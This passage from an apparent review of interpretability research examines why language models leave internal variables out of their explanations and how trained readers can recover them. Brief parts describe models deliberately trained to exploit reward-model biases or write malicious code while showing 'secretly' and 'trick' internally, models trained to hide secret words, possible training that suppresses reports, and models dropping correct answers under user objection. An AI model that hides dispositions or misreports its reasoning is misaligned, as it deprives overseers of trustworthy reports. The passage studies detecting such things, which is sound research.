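Each representation can therefore change without the other, as we would expect if they were independent copies. But the researchers changed the prompt, did not change the activations directly, and did not test whether the model's behaviour followed the probe. The probe may have tracked a representation that no later step used.

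### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Another pair of tasks shows that a variable's role can also differ within the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested a test that psychologists use to separate deliberate from automatic responses. The person must either give the answer that comes to mind or avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test using 63 items. One item was a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one.

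The researchers removed the lens vector for the implied concept, here "France", from one of two ranges of layers. Removing it from late layers, 75 to 92 on the 100-point scale, made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 barely affected the naming task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. Disturbing the activations by the same amount along another country's vector had a significantly smaller effect.

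The earlier representation therefore seems to help the model hold back an answer, and the later one seems to help it give an answer. A researcher who removed the concept only from the earlier layers would find almost no effect on naming and might wrongly conclude that the model's reports do not use the J-space. Researchers should therefore compare effects on use and report over the same layers, and try more than one range of layers.

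### Suppressing the J-space across 14 tasks

The experiments so far changed one concept at a time. To test which abilities need the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position, across a range of layers that was wider in stronger versions of the test. They did not suppress the vectors for words that the unmodified model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt silent reasoning more than output.

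As a check, the researchers first tried the ablation on the two-hop questions, which the model normally answers almost perfectly. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy fell to nearly zero, while ordinary text prediction got worse by much less. When text prediction did fail, the model usually stayed fluent but lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

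They then compared 14 tasks. Twelve of them fell into two groups:

| Almost unchanged under heavy ablation | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
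| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) | Translation |
| | Summarising |
| | Writing a sonnet |

The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, from GSM8K. In one the model wrote out its working, and in the other it gave only the answer. Performance held up considerably better when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. Once it has written "42", for example, it can read the number from the text in later steps.

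That explanation fits the two-hop results, but the method may also have contributed. Just before the model writes "42", that number is probably among its ten most likely next tokens, which the ablation spares. When the model gives only the final answer, the intermediate numbers get less of this protection because it is not about to write them. Repeating the test without the exemption, or with the intermediate numbers already in the prompt, would help separate the two effects.

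The battery includes a much wider range of tasks than the swaps, but it lacks their main advantage because its tasks differ in much more than how they use one variable. Most of the tasks where performance held have a short list of possible answers or an answer already in the prompt, while most of those where it dropped require the model to generate an answer. The trivia result is harder to explain, because Gurnee and colleagues count one-step recall as automatic, yet performance dropped on trivia questions and not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Perhaps recognising a correct answer among the options depends less on the J-space than producing it does, or perhaps many trivia questions require an inference before the recall.

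The researchers propose that a model needs the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need it, so an investigator has to run the experiment for each new task.

### Dehaene and Naccache's reading

The comparison between automatic and flexible tasks comes from neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache developed the global neuronal workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. According to this theory, the brain consists largely of specialised circuits that work in parallel and without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when a network of neurons with long connections selects it and makes it available to all these circuits. If the theory is right, replacing an item in the workspace should alter reports and flexible reasoning but not routine processing.

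Dehaene and Naccache think the swaps support this, and call the paper a landmark in research on consciousness. They find it especially striking that line length, which is normally outside the J-space, enters it when a question requires it. They interpret this as the same information changing from an automatic form to an accessible one.

Dehaene and Naccache also have several reservations. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly. A stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off a large, lasting response or fades away. They saw no such all-or-nothing entry in the first results. Anthropic then added the experiment with blended country names, which they welcome, but they still think the effect needs a fuller demonstration.

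Capacity also differs. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, whereas about 25 lens vectors are active at once, though many of these overlap in meaning. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the lens at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

Tasks also show some sign of competing with each other. While copying a sentence, the model could silently solve a small arithmetic problem, and the answer reached the top five words in the lens on 95 percent of trials. This fell to 72 percent when the model also had to think about something else, such as citrus fruits. Dehaene and Naccache consider the drop moderate and say it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

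They also point out that the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. They acknowledge that the sequence of layers and the model's access to its own earlier output may partly make up for this.

Most of these objections concern how closely the J-space resembles a human workspace. Even if the resemblance were poor, the difference between stating a line's length and wrapping a line would remain. Competition between variables matters more for testing, because a question that brings one variable into the J-space could push out another that the model needs. An investigator should therefore check that asking for a report doesn't change how the model performs the task.

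Their commentary also led to a promising new comparison. People can learn without awareness that one signal predicts another if the two overlap in time, but they seem to need awareness if a gap of a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of unrelated words between them varies. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Because the variable stays the same and only the distance changes, these tasks are more closely matched than most in the battery.

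### When a model states a rule but doesn't follow it

*Scaffolding the Strategist* measured the opposite gap, between stating a principle and acting on it. The questions for this comparison included working out a rival's costs from its prices. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly.

Without any special prompting, GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 8 answers (29.6 percent) and carried it out in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 10 (37.0 percent) and carried it out in 5 (18.5 percent). Each figure comes from 27 answers, three for each combination of three questions and three wordings.

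When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to state its principles, then make predictions, then decide, its two rates matched at 7 of 27 answers each. The paper describes the gap as fully closed, but it also reports a gap of 14.8 percent, or 4 answers, for the same condition. If that figure counts answers with the right principle but the wrong execution, the two groups of 7 share only 3 answers, and the other 4 correctly executed answers lacked the right principle.

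Even a large and consistent gap of this kind would be weaker evidence about internal variables than a swap. A model may need only a remembered fact to state that rival firms should move apart, but it needs several steps of calculation to find the best location and price. It could fail at the calculation while using the right principle throughout. The paper attributes GPT-4.1-mini's failures to a limited ability to carry out such reasoning, but it reports no activation measurements that could confirm this.

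An open model would allow a more direct test. A researcher could find a representation of the principle that firms should move apart, replace it with a representation of the principle that they should move together, and compare the model's stated advice with the locations it chooses. If only the advice changed, the model would be stating a principle that it does not use to choose locations. If the locations also changed but were still wrong, the model would be using the principle, and the error would be in the calculation that follows.

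## Finding out why a variable is missing from the report

A variable that an investigator expects to find may be missing from a model's explanation for at least seven reasons. The computation may not contain it as a single variable. It may pass between two circuits (groups of connected components that do one job) in a format that no other part of the model reads, or it may sit at a layer or position that the answer can't draw on. The model may have no word for it, or the task may not have called for it. The model may also have given a familiar textbook explanation instead, or have been trained not to mention the variable.

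The seven reasons a variable can be missing from the report look the same to someone who reads only the model's explanation. They lead to different results when a researcher edits the model or changes the question, although several can apply to the same variable at once.

### No single variable to report

A child who works out 226 − 68 on paper borrows from the tens column and can say so afterwards, but a language model may reach 158 without any step like borrowing. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four open models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, complete such problems. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network write the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of these MLPs were enough to get the right answers.

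Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158 fits the third. The researchers called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to patterns of roughly this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percent, from a starting level of 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

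A model that works this way has many causal variables, but none of them is the borrowed ten, so a truthful account of how it got 158 would have to list many small tendencies.

Later work supports this picture. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use a common core of these neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the core neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. Both runs used the same numbers, so the copied activations already favoured the right answer. The result therefore shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits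 for each digit position, so even the answer may be several variables.

To test whether the model lacks the expected variable, a researcher can train a probe to detect it and then swap its value. The probe may succeed even if the model lacks the variable, because the activations contain the digits of a sum, which determine its carries. If the model has the variable, swapping its value should produce the predicted answer. If the model relies on heuristics, the swap should fail, and disabling small groups of neurons should cause errors mainly on the problems that fit those neurons' patterns.

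Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran the probe and the swap on Olmo-3 7B, an open model with released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Dalton paired addition problems so that changing the carry into one column should change only that column's digit in the answer. Probes could read the carries throughout the network, but swaps found by distributed alignment search gave the predicted answer in only 1 of 64 pairs at the earliest checkpoint and 8 of 64 at the last. A simpler edit copied whole activations at one layer, for the eight tokens before the model worked out the column. It succeeded in none of 64 pairs, which by the Wilson formula puts its true success rate below about 6 percent.

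The heuristics explanation predicts this, but Dalton points out that a carry might also exist in a nonlinear form or at a place the edits did not reach.

Some numbers do behave as single variables. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions, either as text or as pictures of text. They found sets of 22 directions near the end of the network, out of 3,840 dimensions, that held the answer. Swapping the values along these directions between two problems made the model write the other problem's complete answer in 69 to 86 percent of cases. This is compatible with the heuristics account, since many small tendencies could combine to produce that late representation. A model can have a single variable for its result without having one for the steps an investigator asks about.

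### One circuit writes it and one reads it

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda suggests that the shared format for concepts solves a coordination problem. Many circuits write or read a concept such as "basketball", but only a few are active on any one prompt, and training on that prompt may push them towards a fairly arbitrary direction. Over many prompts these arbitrary pushes cancel out, while pushes towards the direction for saying "basketball" add up because that direction is the same every time. A variable that passes between only two circuits doesn't need the shared format, so it may never enter it.

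If he is right, a model is least likely to report variables that have a single, routine use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains some evidence for this. Gurnee and colleagues used an automated method to break activations into recurring patterns, and found that only a small fraction lined up with J-lens vectors. Most of the others tracked low-level syntax and bookkeeping. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show how many circuits read each pattern.

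A researcher could test this more directly by editing the variable, tracing which components respond, and then trying the same edit in other tasks. If Nanda's argument is right, the edit will change one behaviour in an orderly way and leave the others unchanged. If the researcher then writes the same value into the J-space, the model should be able to report it. If the heuristics explanation is right, the first edit will have no orderly effect on anything.

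Results from Gemma show that directions can transfer poorly even between representations with the same geometry. Juan and colleagues found directions for addition and subtraction, and reused each set for the other operation in the same medium. The directions kept 77 percent of their effect on average. Between text and pictures of the same operation, they kept only 53 percent, but this rose to 91 percent after the researchers fitted a rotation and a single change of scale. The model had arranged the numbers in the same way but along different directions. A circuit that reads one set of directions could still misread the other, so two representations can have the same geometry without being available to the same reports.

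### The wrong layer or position

An attention head can retrieve only what earlier layers computed. If a value first forms at layer 60 and the heads that retrieve information for answers are at layer 40, those heads can't retrieve the value when a question about it comes later in the text, even though the value affected the model's output at the time.

Position can matter in the same way. When a model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", it represents Alice's height at the words about Alice and again at the words about Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that these representations have different forms, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots, and that the model uses only one of them to answer direct questions about a character.

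The researchers first gave Qwen3 32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences each. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the activations at each full stop and trained a probe to recover the traits of all the characters so far. The probe contained several classifiers and learned which to use for each character at each position. It was right 29.7 percent of the time with one classifier, 47.0 percent with two, and 56.3 percent with four. Guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time. The probe was almost perfect for the current character and also did well for the previous one. The weights of the classifiers for these two cases were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model encodes the same trait along different directions depending on whether it belongs to the current character or the previous one.

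To find out what each form does, Bogdan and Lindsey used lists of six characters and ran 200 trials for each kind of question. In three of the experiments, they copied activations from a run with an altered list, at either the sentence about the relevant character or the one after it. In the experiment on opposite traits, they added directions to the activations instead, because copying would also have transferred any conflict the model had already detected.

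| Question | Does editing the prior-entity form change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Virtually no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

Editing the current-entity form did change the answers to the last two questions. Bogdan and Lindsey compare the result to blindsight, but warn against taking the comparison with the human condition too far.

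The negative result from the name question is the weaker of the two, because Alice's own sentence was intact and could have outweighed the edited copy. The question about whether anyone is tall doesn't have this problem. Nobody in the unedited list was tall, so a single readable trace of "tall" should have been enough for the model to answer yes.

Another experiment attached two facts to the same word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3 32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepares or consumes what, although most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly. The limit may be weaker in newer models, or these models may work around it.

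Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their own finding that the same information can lie inside or outside the J-space. But Bogdan and Lindsey located the two forms with probes rather than the lens, so the prior-entity form could lie partly within the J-space.

If a model can't report a value because of where the value is stored, moving it should restore the report. A researcher could copy a value from a late layer into an earlier one and ask the model again. For the list of characters, the researcher could replace "the previous character is tall" with "the current character is tall" at Bob's words, then check whether the model now says that somebody is tall. The model might name the wrong person, because the new form also ties the trait to Bob, but it would have gained access to the trait.

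### No ready word

The lens misses many concepts that have no single token, but a model can use several tokens to explain a concept. Nanda gives the example of twenty-two. Many models split numbers into digits, so they have no token for 22, yet a model that computes 22 as an intermediate result probably has a direction for it and can certainly write it. The lack of a single token is therefore a better explanation for a variable missing from the lens's list than for one missing from the report. Vocabulary would limit the report only if the variable were hard to put into words at all, for example if it responded to a mixture of contexts that people have no name for.

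Gemma 4 writes its answers digit by digit, and Juan and colleagues show that a readout of the next digit can miss information about the rest of the number. They split each set of 22 directions into 9 that the output layer uses to choose a digit and 13 that it can't read. Those 13 directions alone identified numbers in new problems 75.5 percent of the time, against 5 percent by chance. The researchers then took pairs of numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only those 13 directions. The model still wrote the 5, but in 77.6 percent of cases it followed with the other number's second digit. The logit lens would miss this information, but the J-lens might recover some of it because it counts effects on later tokens.

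A researcher can test whether the model only lacks a word for the variable by supplying one. The template lens does this for known phrases. Other methods turn an activation into free text, but according to Gurnee and colleagues they require more resources and sometimes produce descriptions that the activation doesn't support. The researcher could also teach the model an invented word, using examples labelled by the value of the variable, and then change the variable without changing the text. If the model lacked only a word, its use of the new word should change with the variable. If the variable only carries information between two circuits, the new word shouldn't help the model report it.

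### Nothing in the task called for it

Sonnet 4.5 prepares number words for the length of a line when a question requires them, but hardly ever when it is only wrapping text. When a variable might be missing for this reason, the easiest test is to change the question and keep the passage the same. If the variable was missing because of the task, it should now appear in the lens, and swapping it for another value should change the value the model states to match.

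An investigator should try putting the question both before and after the passage. If the question comes first, the model can put the length into a reportable form while it reads. If the question comes last, a transformer's activations at the passage can't depend on it, so the model has to build that form from stored activations or work out the length again. A report that is correct only when the question comes first suggests that the model can't retrieve the value afterwards, which is when most requests for an explanation come.

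Gurnee and colleagues have shown that the task affects what enters the J-space, and they suspect a process like selective attention, but the mechanism is not yet known. To look for it, researchers could run the model on the same passage after two different questions, one that brings number words into the lens and one that doesn't. They could then copy the output of one component at a time from the first run into the second. Any component whose output made the number words appear would be part of the mechanism. Until somebody finds it, "nothing called for it" describes when a variable goes missing, but can't be used to predict whether a new task will call for it.

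### A textbook account in its place

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 included carrying a one, but the researchers who traced the computation found no such step. The model may have been unable to report its actual method, or it may have been able to but given the schoolbook method instead.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by keeping the model from relying on the textbook account. One way is to ask something that account doesn't answer, such as whether the model estimated the total before it worked out the last digit. Another is to suppress the J-lens vector for "carry" while the model explains itself. If the textbook account was displacing a true report, the model should now report the real variable, and the report should change when the researcher edits that variable. If the variable was unreportable, the model will probably give another plausible explanation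 that doesn't change with the edit.

A textbook account can also become true if the model writes it before the answer. Dalton had Olmo-3 work through additions in writing, then blocked attention to one piece of the working at a time and measured how much later predictions changed. At the final checkpoint, statements about carries had more influence than matched random statements. Written carries therefore affected what the model did next, even though Dalton could not reliably control internal ones. The model's remark about carrying could be at least partly true of a sum it worked through in writing, though it would be false of one it did silently.

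### Training against reporting

A model might have the variable in a form it can report, understand the question and still leave the variable out because training penalised mentioning it. The closest evidence comes from two models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to give answers that the biased reward models used in its training would score highly, and the other tended to write malicious code. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the lens for the first model and "secretly" and "trick" for the second. They found these words at the start of responses, on prompts where the models' visible behaviour was unremarkable.

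A trained disposition can thus be visible in the J-space but not in the output. This does not show that training suppressed a report, because an ordinary answer would leave out most of what the lens displays anyway.

A proper test would compare checkpoints from before and after the training suspected of suppressing the report. If it did, the variable should be equally easy to find at both checkpoints, and editing it should change behaviour equally in both, but only the earlier model's reports should follow the edits. Olmo-3 makes part of this comparison possible. Dalton's probes read the carries about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, which is the first thing to establish. The earlier checkpoint may be worse at answering questions in general, so the comparison also needs questions about variables that the training is unlikely to have suppressed.

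### Line width and addition

The table applies the seven explanations to the two best-studied cases. The line-width column combines evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4.5.

| Explanation | Line width, during wrapping | Addition of 36 and 59 |
|---|---|---|
| No single variable | Unlikely: edits to the count move the line break | Survives for the carry, which the model doesn't seem to compute |
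| One writer, one reader | Survives: a few specialised heads compare count and width | Survives, but untested |
| Wrong layer or position | Possible: the count forms in very early layers | Untested |
| No ready word | Unlikely: the model states the length when asked | Unlikely: "about 92" and "ends in 5" are easy to say |
| Nothing called for it | Survives: number words appear when a question needs them | Possible: the question didn't require the real steps |
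| Textbook account | Untested: the question was about the length, not the method | Survives: the explanation matches the school method |
| Training against reporting | Unlikely: the model gives the length freely | No evidence |

For line width, the two best-supported explanations can both be true. The wrapping circuit may store the width in a private format, which would explain why we can't read its copy through the lens. The task would then determine whether the model also makes a reportable copy. The model might derive that copy from the wrapping circuit's copy or compute it separately.

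For addition, the textbook account explains what the model said but not why its report left out the real steps. Those steps, a rough total and a last digit, resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. The model may be able to report each of these variables when asked about it specifically, or the variable may be available only to the next step in the sum. Editing the last digit and then asking the model for it directly would help show which is true of that digit.

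## Making more variables reportable

If a model leaves a variable out of its explanations, researchers can train the model to report it, or train a second model to read it from the first model's activations. Both approaches have produced more accurate descriptions of what models do. But training can also teach a model to guess well, so a more accurate description doesn't show that the variable itself now affects the report.

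### Preferences that never appear in the text

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a set of preferences without ever describing them. They assigned 100 characters one kind of choice each. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and square footage, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character chose the option with the higher score:

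score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + w5 × x5

Each x is an attribute's value on a common scale, and each w is that attribute's weight. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −30 for square footage, and two condos match on everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, one condo has 0.9 for height and 0.8 for size, so its score is 54 − 24 = 30. The other has 0.5 and 0.1, so its score is 30 − 3 = 27. Macbeth chooses the larger condo because its ceilings are higher, even though he prefers less square footage.

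The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character. These examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

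To get a report, the researchers presented a new choice and asked the model to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They asked each question in a separate conversation so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. As a control, they asked the original models the same questions, which those models could only answer by guessing from common sense.

Next, they trained each model to report the correct weights for half the characters, tested it on the other half, and then repeated this with the halves swapped. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights that best explained their choices.

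| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models guessing the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports too | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

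The second row matters most for what a model can report. An attribute weight is a parameter of a procedure because it determines how much an attribute counts towards a choice. The weights appeared in no training example, and the models had not yet been trained to state them, but they still did so with moderate accuracy. Models can therefore sometimes report a parameter of a procedure. However, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the learned weights. The study also inferred the weights from the models' choices and did not locate them inside the models.

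The results for new characters are harder to interpret. Random weights rule out common sense as an explanation, but the models' expectations about Jean Valjean's breakfast probably come from common sense. Training on reports might have improved the models' access to their own weights, or it might have taught them to express ordinary expectations as numbers. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses would help distinguish these possibilities.

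Singh and colleagues call the study the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report. Plunkett and colleagues, who ran it, leave open whether the models introspect, because training on choices might have taught the models to give matching reports as a side effect.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests how more variables could become reportable. It fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. It had apparently learned to associate each prompt with a word, and could use that association to answer the prompt and questions about its answer.

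### Teaching a model the results of experiments on itself

Researchers can also train a model on facts that only an experiment on its activations would reveal. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on a fixed target model and trained a copy of it, the explainer, to state the results. They asked three kinds of question: which inputs activate a given direction in the residual stream, how replacing a particular activation would change the output, and whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the answer to a multiple-choice question.

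In the activation-replacement question, the target might be given "Paris is the capital of", with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the replacement activation as an extra input and had to predict whether the target's answer would change and, if so, to what. The researchers compared Qwen3 8B explaining itself with Llama 3.1 8B explaining Qwen3 8B after training on the same results. The table shows how often each explainer's whole prediction was correct.

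| Explainer of Qwen3 8B | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen reported that the hint had made a difference only 8.6 percent of the time, although by design it did in about half the cases. Llama learned nearly as much about replaced activations from the same examples, so most of the improvement on that task did not require special access. Qwen's advantage over Llama was larger for hints, at 25 percentage points.

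That advantage may not come from access to the reasons for a choice. Discussing an earlier study, Singh and colleagues point out that a model can predict its own output by silently working out what it would answer. The trained copy of Qwen could do this with and without the hint and compare the results. Its report would then depend on its own processing, but it would describe a later simulation and would not draw on the variable that carried the hint's influence.

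The experiments on directions suggest that the advantage depends partly on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. Explainers built from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B about equally well, while Llama 3.1 70B did worse. The 70B model improved considerably when Li and colleagues first trained a mapping between its activations and the target's. So an explainer may not need to be the same model as the target, provided it can interpret the format of the target's activations.

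Even when the explainer starts as a copy of the target, training changes only the explainer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The trained explainer reports on an earlier version of itself, which is useful for understanding that version but doesn't make the original model's own reports more reliable.

### Training a separate reader

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle also begins as a copy of the target. A researcher records activations from the target, writes a question for the oracle, and puts placeholder tokens in front of it. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds one recorded activation at each placeholder:

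new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the bars denote length. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from different layers have comparable strength. The oracle then answers in ordinary words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the target had received, some were yes/no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other groups had trained to keep secrets. In one test, versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's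 internals. The oracle's training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

An oracle can make a variable available to an investigator without making it reportable by the target. Like a probe, it can also read information that the target never uses. The oracle may even answer through its own reasoning: if the activations reveal most of the text, it can reconstruct the text and work from that, as any outside reader could. Researchers call this text inversion.

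Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They split the target's written reasoning into two parts, took activations from the first, and had another model write questions about the second. The questions had to be hard to answer from the first part's words alone but plausible to answer from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers describe the gain in capability as marginal, although the answers became more specific and easier to use.

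The oracle still often invented details, but repeating the question helped identify them. The oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6 percent of the time when asked once. The researchers then asked ten times and kept only words that appeared in at least eight answers. This left 19.4 percent of the cases, of which 94.3 percent were right. The method works only if the oracle's errors vary, because a false inference repeated every time would also pass the filter.

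### Turning activations into text and back

To train an oracle on questions, researchers need to know the right answers. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation it came from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the target model. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The two train together to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

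loss = average of |h − reconstruct(verbalize(h))|²

The resulting autoencoders accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations. The loss does not require the text to be readable or true, since any code that the reconstructor can decode would work. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for drifting too far from ordinary language.

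The descriptions can still suggest useful hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a user whose first language was Russian well before any Russian appeared in the output. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the previous line mentioned that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts. This is good evidence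 that something in the description corresponded to the plan, but not that every claim in it was true. The descriptions often got the theme right but the details wrong, such as naming a king from the right dynasty whom the text hadn't mentioned.

### Can a reader recover the steps of a sum?

Arithmetic is a demanding test for these readers because a vague description of the theme is not enough. Researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B about 900 competition maths problems written for school students. The models had to answer at once, without written working. An autoencoder for each model then described the activation just before the answer, and a language model graded the descriptions. The descriptions for Qwen were of little use. The table covers the other two models on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model answered 45 correctly.

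| The description … | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| hints at how the model got it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| reads like a line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, the problem asked for the slope of a line, and Gemma's description included the formula, a calculated value and the final answer. But even a good description may be invented. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten imitation descriptions from the problem alone, the reconstructor rebuilt the activation as accurately from the best of them as from the real description.

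The researchers also varied one number in a problem, the price of a can of soup. For all three models, the average activation across the variants was closer to the true activation than the autoencoder's reconstruction was. The autoencoders were therefore too imprecise to track such a number reliably, although Gemma's partly responded to it.

An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B gave more convincing worked solutions when it received the activations for the whole problem. But its solutions were good about as often when Qwen's answer was badly wrong as when it was correct. The oracle had probably recovered the problem and solved it itself. An investigator who saw only the successful cases would have learned a way to solve the problem, but not how Qwen solved it.

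These failures may be partly due to the models themselves, since a model that guesses the answer has no intermediate steps to recover. Larger models may do more calculation in a single pass. A better test would use a sum whose intermediate values researchers have already traced and edited. If they replaced one of these values, a reader that was tracking the calculation should report the new value, while one that had solved the problem from the text should still report the original.

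### A new route or a learned theory

The same question arises when a model learns to report on itself. Suppose a model states more accurately after training how much weight it gives to ceiling height. The training may have created a causal path from the weight to the report, or it may have taught the model a theory of how similar models tend to choose.

Models already seem to have theories of this kind. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and how this varied by subject. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions.

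The researchers then asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general". When the models could see the exact questions, these predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the model's own behaviour, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Asking a model about itself therefore gave no detectable advantage in predicting its behaviour. The answers were also biased, since the models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

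This doesn't contradict the results on attribute weights, because a general theory wouldn't predict random weights, whereas many of the behaviours that Blandfort and Pawar measured are similar across models. It does show why accuracy alone can't establish how a model produces its reports. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow predictions, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting, so the trained model was partly describing how it behaved before fine-tuning.

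A researcher can distinguish a route from a theory by changing the variable after training has ended, which tests whether the report is grounded. Suppose a model has learned to report a weight of 60 for ceiling height, and an edit to its activations makes it choose as if the weight were −60. A report that draws on the weight should fall to about −60, while one that comes from a theory, a memorised answer or a separate copy of the weight should stay near 60.

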